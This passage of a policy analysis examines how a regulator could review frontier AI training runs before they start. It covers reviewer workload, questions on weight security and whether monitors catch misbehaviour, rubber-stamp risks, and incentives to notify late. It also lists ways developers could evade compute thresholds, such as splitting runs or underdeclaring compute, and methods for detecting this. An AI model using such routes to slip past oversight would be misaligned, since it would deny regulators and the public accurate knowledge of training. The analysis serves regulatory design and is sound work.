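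Even so, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. A regulator with a legal right to the full file could avoid the redactions, but the evidence would still be hard to interpret and combine, and more so before training.

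### How many filings, and how many reviewers?

The number of filings depends heavily on the compute threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed various amounts of training compute by the end of 2028. They projected the world's supply of AI compute, estimated the share developers would use for training, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to past patterns.

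Their median forecast was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). When they wrote in April 2025, there were about 30 models above the lower threshold and two above the higher one. A threshold that moved with the frontier would cover a much steadier number of models. They expected 14 to 16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, which is consistent with Belfield's five to twenty.

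These counts are only a rough guide to filings. They include models that developers might never offer in Europe or the United States, but exclude runs whose models never reach the public. Kumar and Manning's data also cover only notable models, so the totals may be too low, especially for models well below the frontier.

Suppose a regulator has 20 technical reviewers who can each spend 40 weeks a year on filings, or 800 reviewer-weeks in total. The table divides those weeks by the average number of new models per year from April 2025 to the end of 2028. For the moving threshold, it uses 15 models a year.

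| Threshold | Filings a year | Reviewer-weeks per filing |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 15 | 53 |
| 10^26 FLOP, median forecast | 22 | 36 |
| 10^25 FLOP, median forecast | 37 | 22 |
| 10^25 FLOP, top of the range | 75 | 11 |

Since the forecast numbers for the fixed thresholds rise each year, reviewers would have less time per filing in 2028 than these averages. A smaller team would have proportionately less. Five reviewers could spend about five reviewer-weeks on each filing above 10^25 FLOP in the median case. That is enough to read the documents carefully and question the developer, but probably not to test the developer's security.

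AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, across subjects including hacking, chemistry and biology. That is roughly 15 a year, about as many as a moving threshold would produce. But AISI studies models that already exist, and it depends on developers for early access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic didn't let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

The EU's AI Office can also consult a scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about the recent incidents and is planning work on evaluations, hacking, loss of control and other risks. Its members could advise on a difficult filing, but they meet periodically and can't replace full-time reviewers.

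Another way to get more reviewers is to place them inside the companies. Hungary has proposed sending EU safety teams into frontier laboratories. The AI Office will hold a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, independent experts with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what these evaluators should be able to see and mentions advance notice of new training methods as one possibility. Such notice would be especially useful before a run, because evaluators who already knew the company could spot a significant change much faster than someone reading a file for the first time.

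So far the companies have chosen their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess, and names the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as partners alongside METR. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, although it believes that pooled or government funding would be better. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. A law could answer the last objection by giving evaluators a right of access, but it couldn't quickly increase the number of people with the necessary skills.

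A programme review would reduce the number of separate filings to examine, and METR has also tried something close to one. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month, rather than the release of one model.

### Questions for a review

A regulator with 22 reviewer-weeks per filing could divide them as follows. This illustrative allocation puts most of the effort into questions that inspectors can answer before training.

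| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Reviewer-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Could a thief or an employee copy the weights? | A simulated theft, access records | 5 |
| Could the model reach the internet when it shouldn't? | Connection tests in every environment, including those of outside partners | 2 |
| Would the monitors notice misbehaviour? | The share of transcripts they cover, and the share of planted examples they catch | 4 |
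| Who can stop the run, and after what result? | A written rule with a named person, a rehearsal, records of the last pause | 2 |
| How capable was the previous model, and how did it behave? | Repeated tests, raw transcripts, scoring rules, partial progress on long tasks | 4 |
| Does the declared compute fit the hardware and schedule? | Chip numbers, planned dates, the loss curve from small runs | 1 |
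| How accurate were the developer's last forecasts? | Scored predictions from earlier runs, and new ranges for this one | 1 |
| What is new in the training method? | A description of the changes, results from small experiments | 1 |
| How will the developer look for new abilities and unwanted behaviour? | A test schedule, the number of attempts per test, the weeks reserved for outside testers | 2 |

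Three reviewers could finish this in a little over seven weeks, just within the eight that the two-stage timetable allows for the outline. If they had already inspected the same data centre and monitoring system that year, they could skip most of the work on the first three questions and spend the time saved, up to 11 reviewer-weeks, on testing the previous model more thoroughly.

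## When does review become a rubber stamp?

A review is a rubber stamp if its outcome would be the same whatever the filing contained. To check this, we need to know how the regulator would have treated a different filing, which its past decisions don't show directly.

To test whether review has become a rubber stamp, an outside auditor could send the regulator a file with a serious flaw planted in it a few times a year and see whether anyone objects. Developers test their monitors in a similar way, by planting known misbehaviour in the transcripts being monitored. Another test is to compare how the regulator treats strong and weak files. A regulator that asks the same six questions about every plan and clears each one as soon as the answers arrive would fail both tests, even if it looked busy.

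### Why a high approval rate proves little

A regulator can approve nearly every application and still demand changes. *Evaluation of clinical trials by Ethics Committees in Germany* reports a 2011 survey of drug companies whose trials needed a committee's approval. The committees rejected only four of 251 applications because of the study design, but they raised no objections to only 16. They objected to the trial protocol in more than half of the applications. Objections to the patient information and consent form were even more common, so some of the changes may have been small.

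n-Lorem, an organisation that develops treatments for patients with extremely rare diseases, had a similar experience with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to *Addressing the needs of nano-rare patients*, the FDA had rejected none of its applications to begin treatment, but its reviews were thorough and involved numerous queries. This is the applicant's own account, and applicants have reason to be polite about their regulator.

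Filers may also correct problems in their plans before the regulator sees them. *A Retrospective Analysis of Applications for Registration of Generic Medicines* found that Zimbabwe's regulator approved medicines most often when they came from regions that follow international drug standards. These medicines had usually been through a rigorous review at home, which would have resolved the major deficiencies.

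Suppose 20 of 100 planned training runs have serious weaknesses. Because the developers expect a strict review, they fix 12 and drop six. The regulator receives 94 plans, refuses the two that are still weak, and approves the other 92, or 98%. A regulator that read nothing would have approved 100%. The two approval rates are almost the same, even though the strict review led developers to fix or drop 18 weak plans before filing.

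A lazy regulator could use the same argument as an excuse, claiming that all the weak plans disappeared before they reached it. To support that claim, it would need to show what developers had changed.

### When the reviewer can't test the claims

Review becomes a rubber stamp when the reviewer can't check what the company says. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) describes how this happened with Google. Under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and antitrust law, Google had to pay for regular independent assessments of its privacy programme. In the first report, from 2012, the assessor cited Google's own answers to questions as evidence that the company had a process for identifying privacy risks. The assessor also relied on Google's description of its programme to conclude that the privacy controls worked.

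Waldman contrasts this kind of assessment with an audit, where the auditor examines the evidence independently. The public report was redacted, so the assessor may have seen more than it shows. But if the assessor relied only on what Google said, a worse programme with an equally confident description would also have passed.

Penalties for false statements help only if the regulator discovers that the statements are false. In November 2024 the US Justice Department accused the home healthcare company Amedisys of falsely certifying that it had fully answered questions about a merger, and Amedisys later agreed to pay $1.1 million. In January 2025 the department accused the investment firm KKR of altering and withholding documents in its merger filings. The KKR case is still in court, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, and the maximum penalty is more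 than $650 million.

### When the deadline passes

If a plan can go ahead once the deadline passes, an overloaded regulator can let it through by doing nothing. This can happen under the GDPR too, although silence doesn't count as approval there.

A sudden rise in filings can reduce the share that regulators examine closely, as US merger control shows. Companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. They can then close the deal unless one of the agencies has issued a "second request", a demand for more information that extends the wait. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2021, the number of reported deals rose from 1,637 to 3,520, but the number of second requests rose only from 48 to 66. The share of deals that received one fell from 3.0% to 1.9%, and then to 1.6% the following year. By 2024, the number of reported deals had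 fallen to 2,031 and the share was back at 3.0%.

The extra deals may have been less worrying than usual. But understaffed agencies would produce the same pattern, and the figures can't show which explanation is right.

A regulator short of time can gain more if the law lets it pause the deadline, as a second request does. This works only if someone reads the file early enough to see that it needs longer review, which staff cuts make harder. The FDA, which also has 30 days to review applications for first drug trials, has lost about 20% of its workforce, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026). FDA leaders expect AI and more centralised work to make up for the lost staff.

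### When the reviewer can't refuse

A regulator may understand a plan and still be unable to stop it. The European Commission, for example, could ask a developer useful questions about a planned training run, but it has no express power to block it.

A regulator needs political support as well as the legal power to refuse. A refusal immediately costs a company money, and the company can complain publicly. If the refusal prevents a disaster, nobody sees the disaster, so few people will defend the regulator.

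The FDA is under this kind of pressure. In March 2026 the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the agency, held a discussion of early drug trials, with funding from a biotechnology trade group. The participants wanted faster and lighter reviews, partly because trials were moving to China and Australia. Companies based in China started 1% of the world's drug trials in 2009 and 32% in 2025. The participants' suggestions included 14-day reviews for well-understood products and a milder name than "clinical hold" for some requests for information made before anyone has received the drug.

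Some of these ideas could improve the review, because FDA staff would have more time for the riskiest drugs. But AI developers can also threaten to move abroad and point to competitors in China. If ministers accept these arguments every time, the regulator will soon learn not to object.

### How much does clearance tell us?

Suppose developers file 100 plans, of which five are dangerous. The regulator objects to 40% of the dangerous plans and, by mistake, to 10% of the safe ones. On average, this gives:

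| | Dangerous plans | Safe plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator objects | 2 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Regulator clears | 3 | 85.5 | 88.5 |

Each plan had a 5% chance of being dangerous before the review and has about a 3.4% chance (3 out of 88.5) after clearance. Of the 11.5 objections, 9.5 (83%) are mistaken.

The general formula is:

P = d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

P is the chance that a cleared plan is dangerous, d is the share of all plans that are dangerous, c is the share of dangerous plans that the regulator catches, and f is the share of safe plans it objects to. Only the catch rate, c, varies in the next table.

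| Catch rate | Dangerous plans cleared | Chance that a cleared plan is dangerous | Share of objections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 5.0% | 95% |
| 40% | 3 | 3.4% | 83% |
| 60% | 2 | 2.3% | 76% |
| 80% | 1 | 1.2% | 70% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 0.3% | 67% |

In the first row, the regulator objects to safe and dangerous plans at the same rate, so a plan it clears is no more likely to be safe than one it objects to. The regulator may still look strict because it objects to ten plans.

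Even a very good reviewer makes more mistaken objections than correct ones here, because safe plans are much more common than dangerous ones. Mistaken objections are tolerable if they lead to a week of questions, but much less so if they end the project.

A review that catches 40% of dangerous plans is still worth having, but it can do harm if people treat clearance as proof of safety. Suppose there are five dangerous plans, and each developer makes its own final check, which would stop half of the dangerous runs. Without a regulator, 2.5 dangerous runs would go ahead on average. With both the regulator and the final checks, only 1.5 would, assuming the two make mistakes independently. But if developers dropped their own checks because the regulator had already cleared the plans, three would go ahead, which is more than with no regulator.

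Investors, insurers and ministers could make the same mistake. Some people in drug development are more careful. A trial can begin if the FDA says nothing within 30 days, but participants in the discussion reported that many investors were sceptical of this silence and that some trial sites refused to start without a message from the agency.

A low catch rate would take a long time to show up in the regulator's record. At 15 filings a year, the regulator would need almost seven years to review 100 plans. If five of those plans were dangerous, a regulator that caught 40% of dangerous plans would have an 8% chance of missing all five, and one that caught 10% would have a 59% chance. A few years without a catch are therefore poor evidence of how well the regulator detects dangerous plans, which is a good reason to test it with planted flaws.

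### Symbolic compliance

The filing can also become a formality for the organisation that writes it. Binns (2017), in *Data protection impact assessments*, argues that the GDPR's requirement to write these assessments is a form of "meta-regulation", in which the authority supervises how organisations manage their own risks and leaves most of the work to them. If the organisations do that work badly, a quick review by the authority will add very little.

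Waldman thinks this is happening across privacy law, and explains it with a theory that the sociologist Lauren Edelman developed from workplace discrimination law. The law is vague or mostly about procedure, so companies' compliance staff decide what it means in practice. They tend to present compliance as a way to protect the company from fines and lawsuits. They then create policies, checklists and paper trails, which judges and regulators eventually accept as evidence that the company has obeyed the law.

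Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff at technology companies. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". A company lawyer said that many of the risk programmes he had seen dealt mainly with risks to the organisation. The EDPS found the same in many assessments by EU bodies. The interviews show how a review can become a formality, but there were too few to show how often this happens, and Waldman acknowledges that many companies take their privacy programmes seriously. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, who generally favours such programmes, wrote on the blog TeachPrivacy that Waldman's criticism "must be reckoned with".

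Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, distinguishes two purposes of an impact assessment. The first is to make developers think about possible harms while they can still change the design. Selbst expects this to work only in organisations that feel a social obligation, not in those that merely want to comply. The second purpose, which can be useful whatever the developer's motives, is to record what developers decided and why, so that policymakers and the public can learn from it.

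The best reply to Waldman rests on the first purpose. The studies reviewed by Iwaya and colleagues suggest that writing an assessment can improve a project even if nobody outside reads it closely. Suppose a team has to name on a form who can stop a training run at three in the morning. The team realises that nobody on the night shift has that authority, and gives it to someone before filing. This makes the run safer, even though the regulator sees only a name.

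This is a good argument for making developers write assessments, but a weaker one for having a regulator review them, since the benefit comes before the regulator does anything. The benefit also depends on someone inside the company who wants an honest answer and has the power to act on it. And if developers learn over several years that nobody reads the files, the less conscientious ones will probably put less work into them.

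A filing made before training would have some value even if the regulator only stored it. After an accident, investigators could use it to compare what the developer promised with what it did. The regulator's copy would have a reliable date. Without one, a company could write its reasons afterwards, as Europol's staff did for much of the EncroChat project.

### Mergers and first drug trials

US merger notification and FDA clearance of drug trials both give the regulator 30 days to respond, and the filer can proceed if the regulator stays silent. But both regulators can stop a plan, and their records suggest that the contents of the filing matter.

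| | US mergers, fiscal year 2025 | New drug applications for trials, fiscal year 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 1,944 | 1,410 |
| Regulator opened an initial investigation | 189 (9.7%) | Not applicable, since the FDA reviews every application |
| Regulator extended the wait or imposed a hold | 41 (2.1%) | 125 (8.9%) |

Congress introduced merger notification in 1976 because companies often completed harmful mergers before the government could examine them, and courts were reluctant to break up a merged company. The argument for consulting regulators before training is similar.

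Today the agencies let most deals through quickly. They opened no investigation into 90.3% of the deals reported in fiscal year 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return*. They were much more likely to investigate very large deals, looking into 53% of those worth more than $10 billion, compared with 4% of those worth between $200 million and $300 million. Size is only a rough guide to whether a merger will harm competition, so this doesn't prove that the agencies chose the right deals to investigate.

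The agencies took action against 18 deals that year, two of which the companies hadn't had to report. They went to court over only five, so a count of court cases would have missed most of these actions. They settled another five by consent, and the companies abandoned four and restructured the remaining four after the agencies raised concerns.

The same system shows that refusals can become automatic too. Companies can ask the agencies to end the waiting period early. The agencies agreed to 861 of 1,133 requests in fiscal year 2020 but to none of 780 in fiscal year 2023. Some of those 780 deals were almost certainly harmless, so the agencies must have been applying a general policy, regardless of what each request contained.

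In 2013, the FDA most often put drug trials on hold because of problems with how the company made the drug, followed by the trial's design and the results of animal tests. More than half of those trials could go ahead within a year. These figures are old, and they cover all first applications to the FDA's main drug centre, including some for drugs that people had already taken. Holds on drug trials later reached a twelve-year high, according to the Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*.

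Rates also differ by type of product. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* found that about a quarter of applications to test plant-based drugs were initially put on hold or withdrawn. That is almost three times the overall rate for 2013, although it covers a longer period and includes withdrawals.

Merger and drug trial reviewers have much more to examine than an AI regulator would have before training. A merger involves existing companies with sales records, customers and competitors. An application for a drug trial follows 12 to 18 months of safety studies, including animal tests, and the FDA can ask for data on the substance that people will receive. An AI regulator could inspect a developer's security in similar depth, but it would have only forecasts of the model's abilities. The FDA's hold rate is therefore weak evidence of how many dangerous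 training runs a regulator could recognise.

Even merger reviewers sometimes find too little information in their files. In February 2025 the agencies introduced a longer form because they considered the old one, then nearly 50 years old, insufficient for modern deals. A court struck down the new form a year later, and the agencies have appealed.

In Australia, a company planning an early drug trial notifies the national regulator, which doesn't assess any data at that point, and an ethics committee reviews both the science and the ethics. The FDA has proposed an optional notification route for some early trials. A notification system can be safe if the committees are good, and nobody can mistake the regulator's silence for a scientific judgement. An AI regulator with too few staff to review every filing would do better to call its system notification than to issue clearances that mean little.

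### Making the review count

Publishing the regulator's reasons would let outsiders see whether it had engaged with a plan. Companies rarely disclose these reasons voluntarily. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* examined 103 letters in which the FDA had declined to consider an application to market a drug or extend its use. Applicants had publicly disclosed at least one of the FDA's reasons for only 11 of the letters.

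Regulators can disclose just as little. Akin Gump's *Agency Time Report* (2026) notes that the US merger agencies issued formal statements on only a fraction of the in-depth investigations that ended in 2025, including only two explaining why they had closed a case. A standard paragraph saying an AI regulator had "carefully considered" the developer's plan would be useless. The regulator would have to leave out security details and trade secrets, but it could still publish which claims it tested, which it accepted without testing, and what it asked the developer to change.

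Random deep audits would deal more directly with claims that nobody checks. Suppose the regulator picks three of its 15 filings each year and spends several extra weeks testing every important statement in them. A developer that makes a false claim in one filing has a 20% chance of being audited. If it repeats the claim in five filings, the chance of at least one audit rises to 67%. Audits also show the regulator what its ordinary reviews miss, but with so few filings, they are better at deterring false claims than at measuring how common they are. If a regulator audited ten cleared plans and found nothing wrong, the true share of bad plans could still plausibly be as high as 26%.

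Conditions make it easier for a regulator to act on moderate doubts. If its only choices are yes and no, it will often say yes because a refusal seems out of proportion. Merger agencies avoid this by asking companies to sell part of the business. In June 2025, the FTC allowed the retailer Alimentation Couche-Tard to buy a chain of petrol stations on condition that 35 of them went to another owner. An AI regulator could let a run start but require a second monitoring team, or a pause at half the planned compute. It would then have to check that the developer had complied. The EDPS could check Europol's compliance only by inspecting. Regulators can also use conditions to avoid ever refusing, so the law should specify which failures rule out a start.

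Clearance also shouldn't protect the developer from later action. US agencies can challenge a merger after the waiting period has ended, and the FDA can halt a trial that has already begun. The possibility of later action makes it riskier for a company to hide something during the review, and gives it a reason to keep checking its own work. Kloza and colleagues would bind a data protection authority to its advice, to encourage organisations to consult. But a compute threshold would give developers less choice about whether to consult, so an AI law has less need to offer them immunity. The law could still treat developers more leniently if they had disclosed the problem and followed the regulator's advice.

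Finally, the regulator should record how many plans changed and in what ways. With two-stage filing, it could compare the outline with the final version and sort the differences into changes to the wording, the safeguards and the run itself. It could also ask developers what they had changed while preparing the outline, though they would have an incentive to exaggerate. A developer might include an obvious flaw so that it could fix it later as a concession, and a regulator that wanted to look effective might ask for trivial changes. Outside experts could reduce both problems by reading a sample of the files and judging whether each change made a dangerous run less likely.

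## Why would a developer notify late or not at all?

Some developers notify late by accident, because they misjudge a date or forget to file. Others may do so deliberately, because they expect to lose more by notifying early than by waiting. A law can make lateness profitable, particularly if developers have to wait for a reply before they start training.

### When early notice pays

For a developer that cares only about money, early notice pays when:

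D + L + O < p × F + B

- D is the cost of any delay to the run.
- L is the expected cost of leaks, for instance if a competitor learns the schedule.
- O is the expected cost of objections, which is the chance that the regulator demands changes multiplied by what they would cost.
- p is the chance that the regulator discovers the missing or late notice.
- F is the penalty.
- B is the benefit of early advice, such as finding a security problem while it is cheap to fix.

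Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, which makes its maximum fine under the AI Act €300 million. The other figures in the table are illustrative.

| | Notification only | Consultation with a standstill |
|---|---|---|
| Delay (D) | None | €50 million |
| Leaks (L) | €2 million | €5 million |
| Objections (O) | €3 million | €20 million |
| Benefit of advice (B) | €1 million | €10 million |
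| Chance of detection needed if the fine is €300 million | 1.3% | 22% |
| Chance of detection needed if the fine is €30 million | 13% | Even certain detection is not enough |

A simple notice is so little burden that even a weak regulator can expect to receive one. A standstill gives developers a much stronger reason to hide a run, so a law that adds one also needs better ways to detect missing notices. The maximum fine may overstate the deterrent, since the fine for a first offence would probably be smaller.

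Turnover can be a poor basis for the fine, because investors often pay for training long before a company has many customers. A start-up with a turnover of €200 million would face a maximum fine of €15 million. If a standstill cost it the same €65 million after subtracting the benefit of advice, it would save money by not notifying, even if the regulator were certain to find out. Only a stronger sanction, such as keeping the model off the European market, would remove that incentive.

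A developer that files late takes less risk than one that never files. Its notice reveals the training run, but not when the developer first knew the run would cross the threshold. To prove the notice was late, the regulator would need internal documents such as budget approvals and chip bookings.

| Policy | Effect on the developer's choice |
|---|---|
| A short, fixed time to reply | Lowers D |
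| Confidential filing | Lowers L |
| Protection for developers that report problems in good faith | Lowers O |
| Energy data, cloud records and whistleblower channels | Raise p |
| Daily penalties or exclusion from the market | Raise F |
| Prompt, useful advice | Raises B |

### Delay and avoidance within the rules

Under the AI Act, the two-week period for notifying the Commission can start when it "becomes known" that a model will cross the threshold, and developers can argue about when that is. For example, a company might approve the budget for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March, fix the final configuration on 1 April, start training on 10 April and pass 10^25 FLOP on 1 June.

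| When the company "knows" | Notice due | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| It approves the budget | 15 March | 26 days before training |
| It fixes the configuration | 15 April | 5 days into training |
| The run passes the threshold | 15 June | 66 days into training |

The last reading conflicts with the Commission's non-binding guidelines, but even between the first two, a notice that is early under one can be late under the other. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators define what counts as "reasonable certainty" about crossing the threshold. A regulator could, for example, require notice as soon as the developer's central estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, even if the plan may still change.

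A developer could also stay below the threshold by planning a run of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that would otherwise have used 1.1 × 10^25 would lose little compute, but one that wanted to use 5 × 10^25 would have to give up about four-fifths of it. Planning below the threshold is therefore mainly an option for companies some way behind the frontier.

Splitting a training run could hide its size. Two companies could each contribute 8 × 10^24 FLOP to the same model, or one company could divide its training between several cloud providers so that no provider sees the total. The Commission adds up the compute used for a single model, but it first has to discover that the pieces belong together.

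Moving effort to post-training is harder to call avoidance, because developers have good technical reasons to do it. Erben and colleagues warn that if companies kept improving old base models with little extra compute, thresholds would stop working as an early warning. In 2025 they saw no sign that this was happening. Lowering the threshold enough to catch these improved models would also bring in many that pose little risk.

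A company can also keep a model in-house, where the duty to notify may not apply, or wait for the rules to change. If regulators review the threshold on fixed dates, Erben and colleagues expect some developers to time their projects around the reviews. For example, a company that expected the threshold to rise in July might postpone a run from May so that it never has to notify.

| Route | What is documented | What is only predicted |
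|---|---|---|
| Arguing over the date | Europol argued with its regulator over whether its models were new enough to require consultation | AI developers will argue over when they "knew" |
| Planning just below the threshold | No public case | Developers will shrink runs to avoid filing |
| Splitting the work | No public case | Developers will divide runs between sites or companies |
| Moving effort to post-training | Post-training uses a growing share of compute | Developers will do it to avoid filing |
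| Keeping the model in-house | OpenAI had a capable research model that it did not plan to release | Developers will withhold models to avoid filing |

The behaviour is real for post-training and in-house models, but the motive is unproven. Motive matters for fines but less for how the law is designed, because the regulator misses the model whatever the developer's reasons.

### Late notices under the old EU rules

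The EU's own institutions have a longer record of filing late. The old prior-checking rules required them to submit risky processing to the EDPS before it began, but in the early years they nearly always submitted it afterwards. The EDPS published the split between advance and late filings for the cases it decided in 2005, and its *Annual Report 2006* did the same a year later.

| Year | Cases decided | Filed before processing began | Filed afterwards |
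|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 34 | 4 | 30 |
| 2006 | 57 | 5 | 52 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 82 |

90% of these filings came too late for a check that was supposed to happen in advance. But most of the institutions had a good excuse, because there was nobody to notify when their processing started. The law came into force in February 2001, and the first Supervisor took office only on 17 January 2004. The EDPS used the term "ex post" for processing that had started before then.

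These figures don't separate old processing from new processing that an institution filed late, but there are signs that some of it was new. In 2006 the ex post cases included certification and attestation procedures for staff, which the EDPS described as new areas. According to its *Annual Report 2012*, the EDPS had cleared the backlog for most institutions, but agencies, especially new ones, were still notifying it of processing they had already put in place. An agency founded after 2004 can't have had processing that predated the Supervisor, so anything it notified late was new.

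Some of those agencies had an excuse, because a new agency has to recruit staff before it has anyone to file a notice about recruitment. The EDPS made an exception for such cases. An AI start-up wouldn't have this problem, since it plans a large run months ahead and needs a substantial team to carry it out.

Deadlines for clearing the backlog brought in more notices. The EDPS asked institutions to submit all their old cases by spring 2007, and its *Annual Report 2010* shows that notices rose from 63 in 2006 to 176 in 2007. In July 2012 it set another deadline, the end of June 2013. It received 272 notices in 2013, 138 of them in June and July. It found that 41 cases hadn't needed checking, compared with eight the year before. Institutions had sent most of the 41 just before the deadline.

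The EDPS accepted notices about processing already under way, though it had no legal basis for doing so. That was practical, but it may have taught institutions that they could file after starting. In May 2018 the EDPS was still telling agencies to stop. In *Phase-out of prior checking under Article 27 of Regulation (EC) No. 45/2001*, Wiewiórowski (2018) reminded six of them that late filing had been a transitional arrangement. The EDPS had announced its end in 2012 and repeated the message twice in 2017. Institutions that still filed late would get only some information about similar past cases, and they couldn't treat the lack of a detailed analysis as tacit approval.

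Late filers also had little reason to answer the regulator's questions quickly, because their systems were already running. By contrast, a hospital that can't launch its triage tool until the regulator replies will answer quickly. In 2006 the EDPS paused its review clock for an average of 73 days per case, up from 30 days in 2005, mostly while it waited for information. In one case it paused the clock for 276 days.

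The institutions' record doesn't fit the inequality perfectly. The EDPS could warn an institution or ban its processing but couldn't impose fines at the time, yet institutions sent it 1,195 notices between 2004 and 2013. Reminders, deadlines and each institution's own data protection officer must have prompted many of these notices. AI developers might respond less well to reminders alone because, unlike public bodies, they have competitors racing to finish first.

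A regulator can discover a project that nobody has filed while reviewing something else. In early 2012 the EDPS was reviewing new investigation procedures at OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, when it learned that OLAF also planned a database that would automatically match incoming information against old case files. The EDPS asked OLAF to suspend the database until it had been checked. The following month OLAF notified the EDPS of another system, for sharing information with foreign investigators, well before finishing it. This allowed the EDPS to review the design during development, and it asked for tighter limits on searches.

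The EDPS also recorded a drawback of early notices. In 2005 it found that filings made before processing began were often less concrete than those about existing systems. In 2013 it had to ask an institution to withdraw a notice because the project had changed substantially during development. A regulator that wants early notice has to accept some vagueness, and shouldn't treat every later change as evidence of bad faith.

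### Fines for late or missing assessments

Data protection authorities can now fine organisations that start a risky project without a proper assessment. In 2019 Sweden's authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor, about €19,000, after a school used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils for three weeks. The school had not adequately assessed the risks or consulted the authority, which learned of the project from news reports. In May 2020 Finland's authority fined the water company Kymen Vesi €16,000 for tracking employees' vehicles without an assessment, and Taksi Helsinki €72,000 for violations that included failing to assess the cameras in its taxis.

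Fines of that size wouldn't change a frontier developer's decision about whether to notify. At a 20% chance of detection, Taksi Helsinki's €72,000 fine would add €14,400 to the expected cost of staying silent. Running 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs more than that in five minutes.

Larger fines are possible. In November 2025 Spain's authority fined the airport operator Aena about €10 million for introducing passenger facial recognition without a valid assessment. But a fine that size is only a fifth of the illustrative €50 million cost of delay, and the developer would pay it only if the authority found out. These cases also include only organisations that authorities caught, so they don't show how many others started early without being caught.

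An order to stop training can harm a developer much more than a fine. If a regulator halted a 90-day run at day 45, the developer could lose more than it had hoped to gain by starting early. But the European Commission has no express power to halt a training run, so the AI Act relies more on fines and restrictions on market access.

### Checking the compute a developer declares

A developer can understate its compute or leave out a run. Erben and colleagues suggest checking declared figures by comparing several estimates, because a false one would then be harder to hide. The developer would submit one estimate based on hardware and another based on parameters and data, and the regulator could ask for the details behind them.

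However, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two even when the estimates are honest. Erben and colleagues consider a difference implausible enough to be evidence of a breach only when it exceeds a factor of ten. The next table shows what this means for a developer that declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

| Estimate from the hardware | Difference | What the regulator can conclude |
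|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.8 times | The developer could be honest |
| 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 times | The developer should explain |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 13 times | There is evidence of a breach |

The comparison is therefore least useful for runs close to the threshold, where developers could gain the most from a small understatement. It is much more useful for detecting a frontier run declared as an ordinary one.

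Energy use provides another estimate of a run's compute. Suppose a cluster uses 20 megawatts for 60 days, and each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. The cluster then has about 14,300 chips. If each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and the run achieves 40% of it, the total is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At 20% utilisation it is 1.5 × 10^25, and at 60% it is 4.4 × 10^25. A developer that declared 8 × 10^24 would have to explain why it used only 11% of its chips' capacity.

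The AI Act already requires developers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models, and the Commission can ask for the records. But the regulator needs figures for the particular run, since an annual total for a data centre that also serves customers would reveal little. A careful developer could also invent consistent chip counts, running times and energy figures. To rule this out, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

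Cloud providers record how many chips each customer rents and for how long so they can bill for them, and the developer doesn't control those records. If one customer rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for two months, that is a strong sign of a large training run. Data traffic between the chips could help distinguish training from other work.

These records usually show the maximum computation a customer could have used for training, rather than the exact amount. A customer that rents 20,000 of the chips described above for 90 days at 40% utilisation could perform 6.2 × 10^25 operations, but it might spend half the time serving its own users. The records are also less independent if the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need to get help from other governments or enforce EU law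 abroad.

Erben and colleagues therefore mention a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud providers for records to support their declarations. Honest developers could clear up doubts this way without a new law, but dishonest ones could decline, so the regulator would have to ask more questions of companies that provided no records.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

To find undeclared runs, a regulator first has to know who could do one. It could require cloud providers to identify customers that rent more than a certain amount of compute, much as banks have to identify their customers. It could also map large clusters from company announcements, chip sales and satellite images. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second.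 The regulator could use such a map to decide whom to question, but couldn't tell from it what the owners are training.

A model's test results can also suggest that its developer used more compute than it declared. If the model performs like others that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the regulator can ask why the developer declared less than 10^25. Better training methods or distillation from another model could explain the performance, so a high score justifies a spot check but doesn't prove the declaration was false. The regulator can make this comparison only after training, and only if it can test the model.

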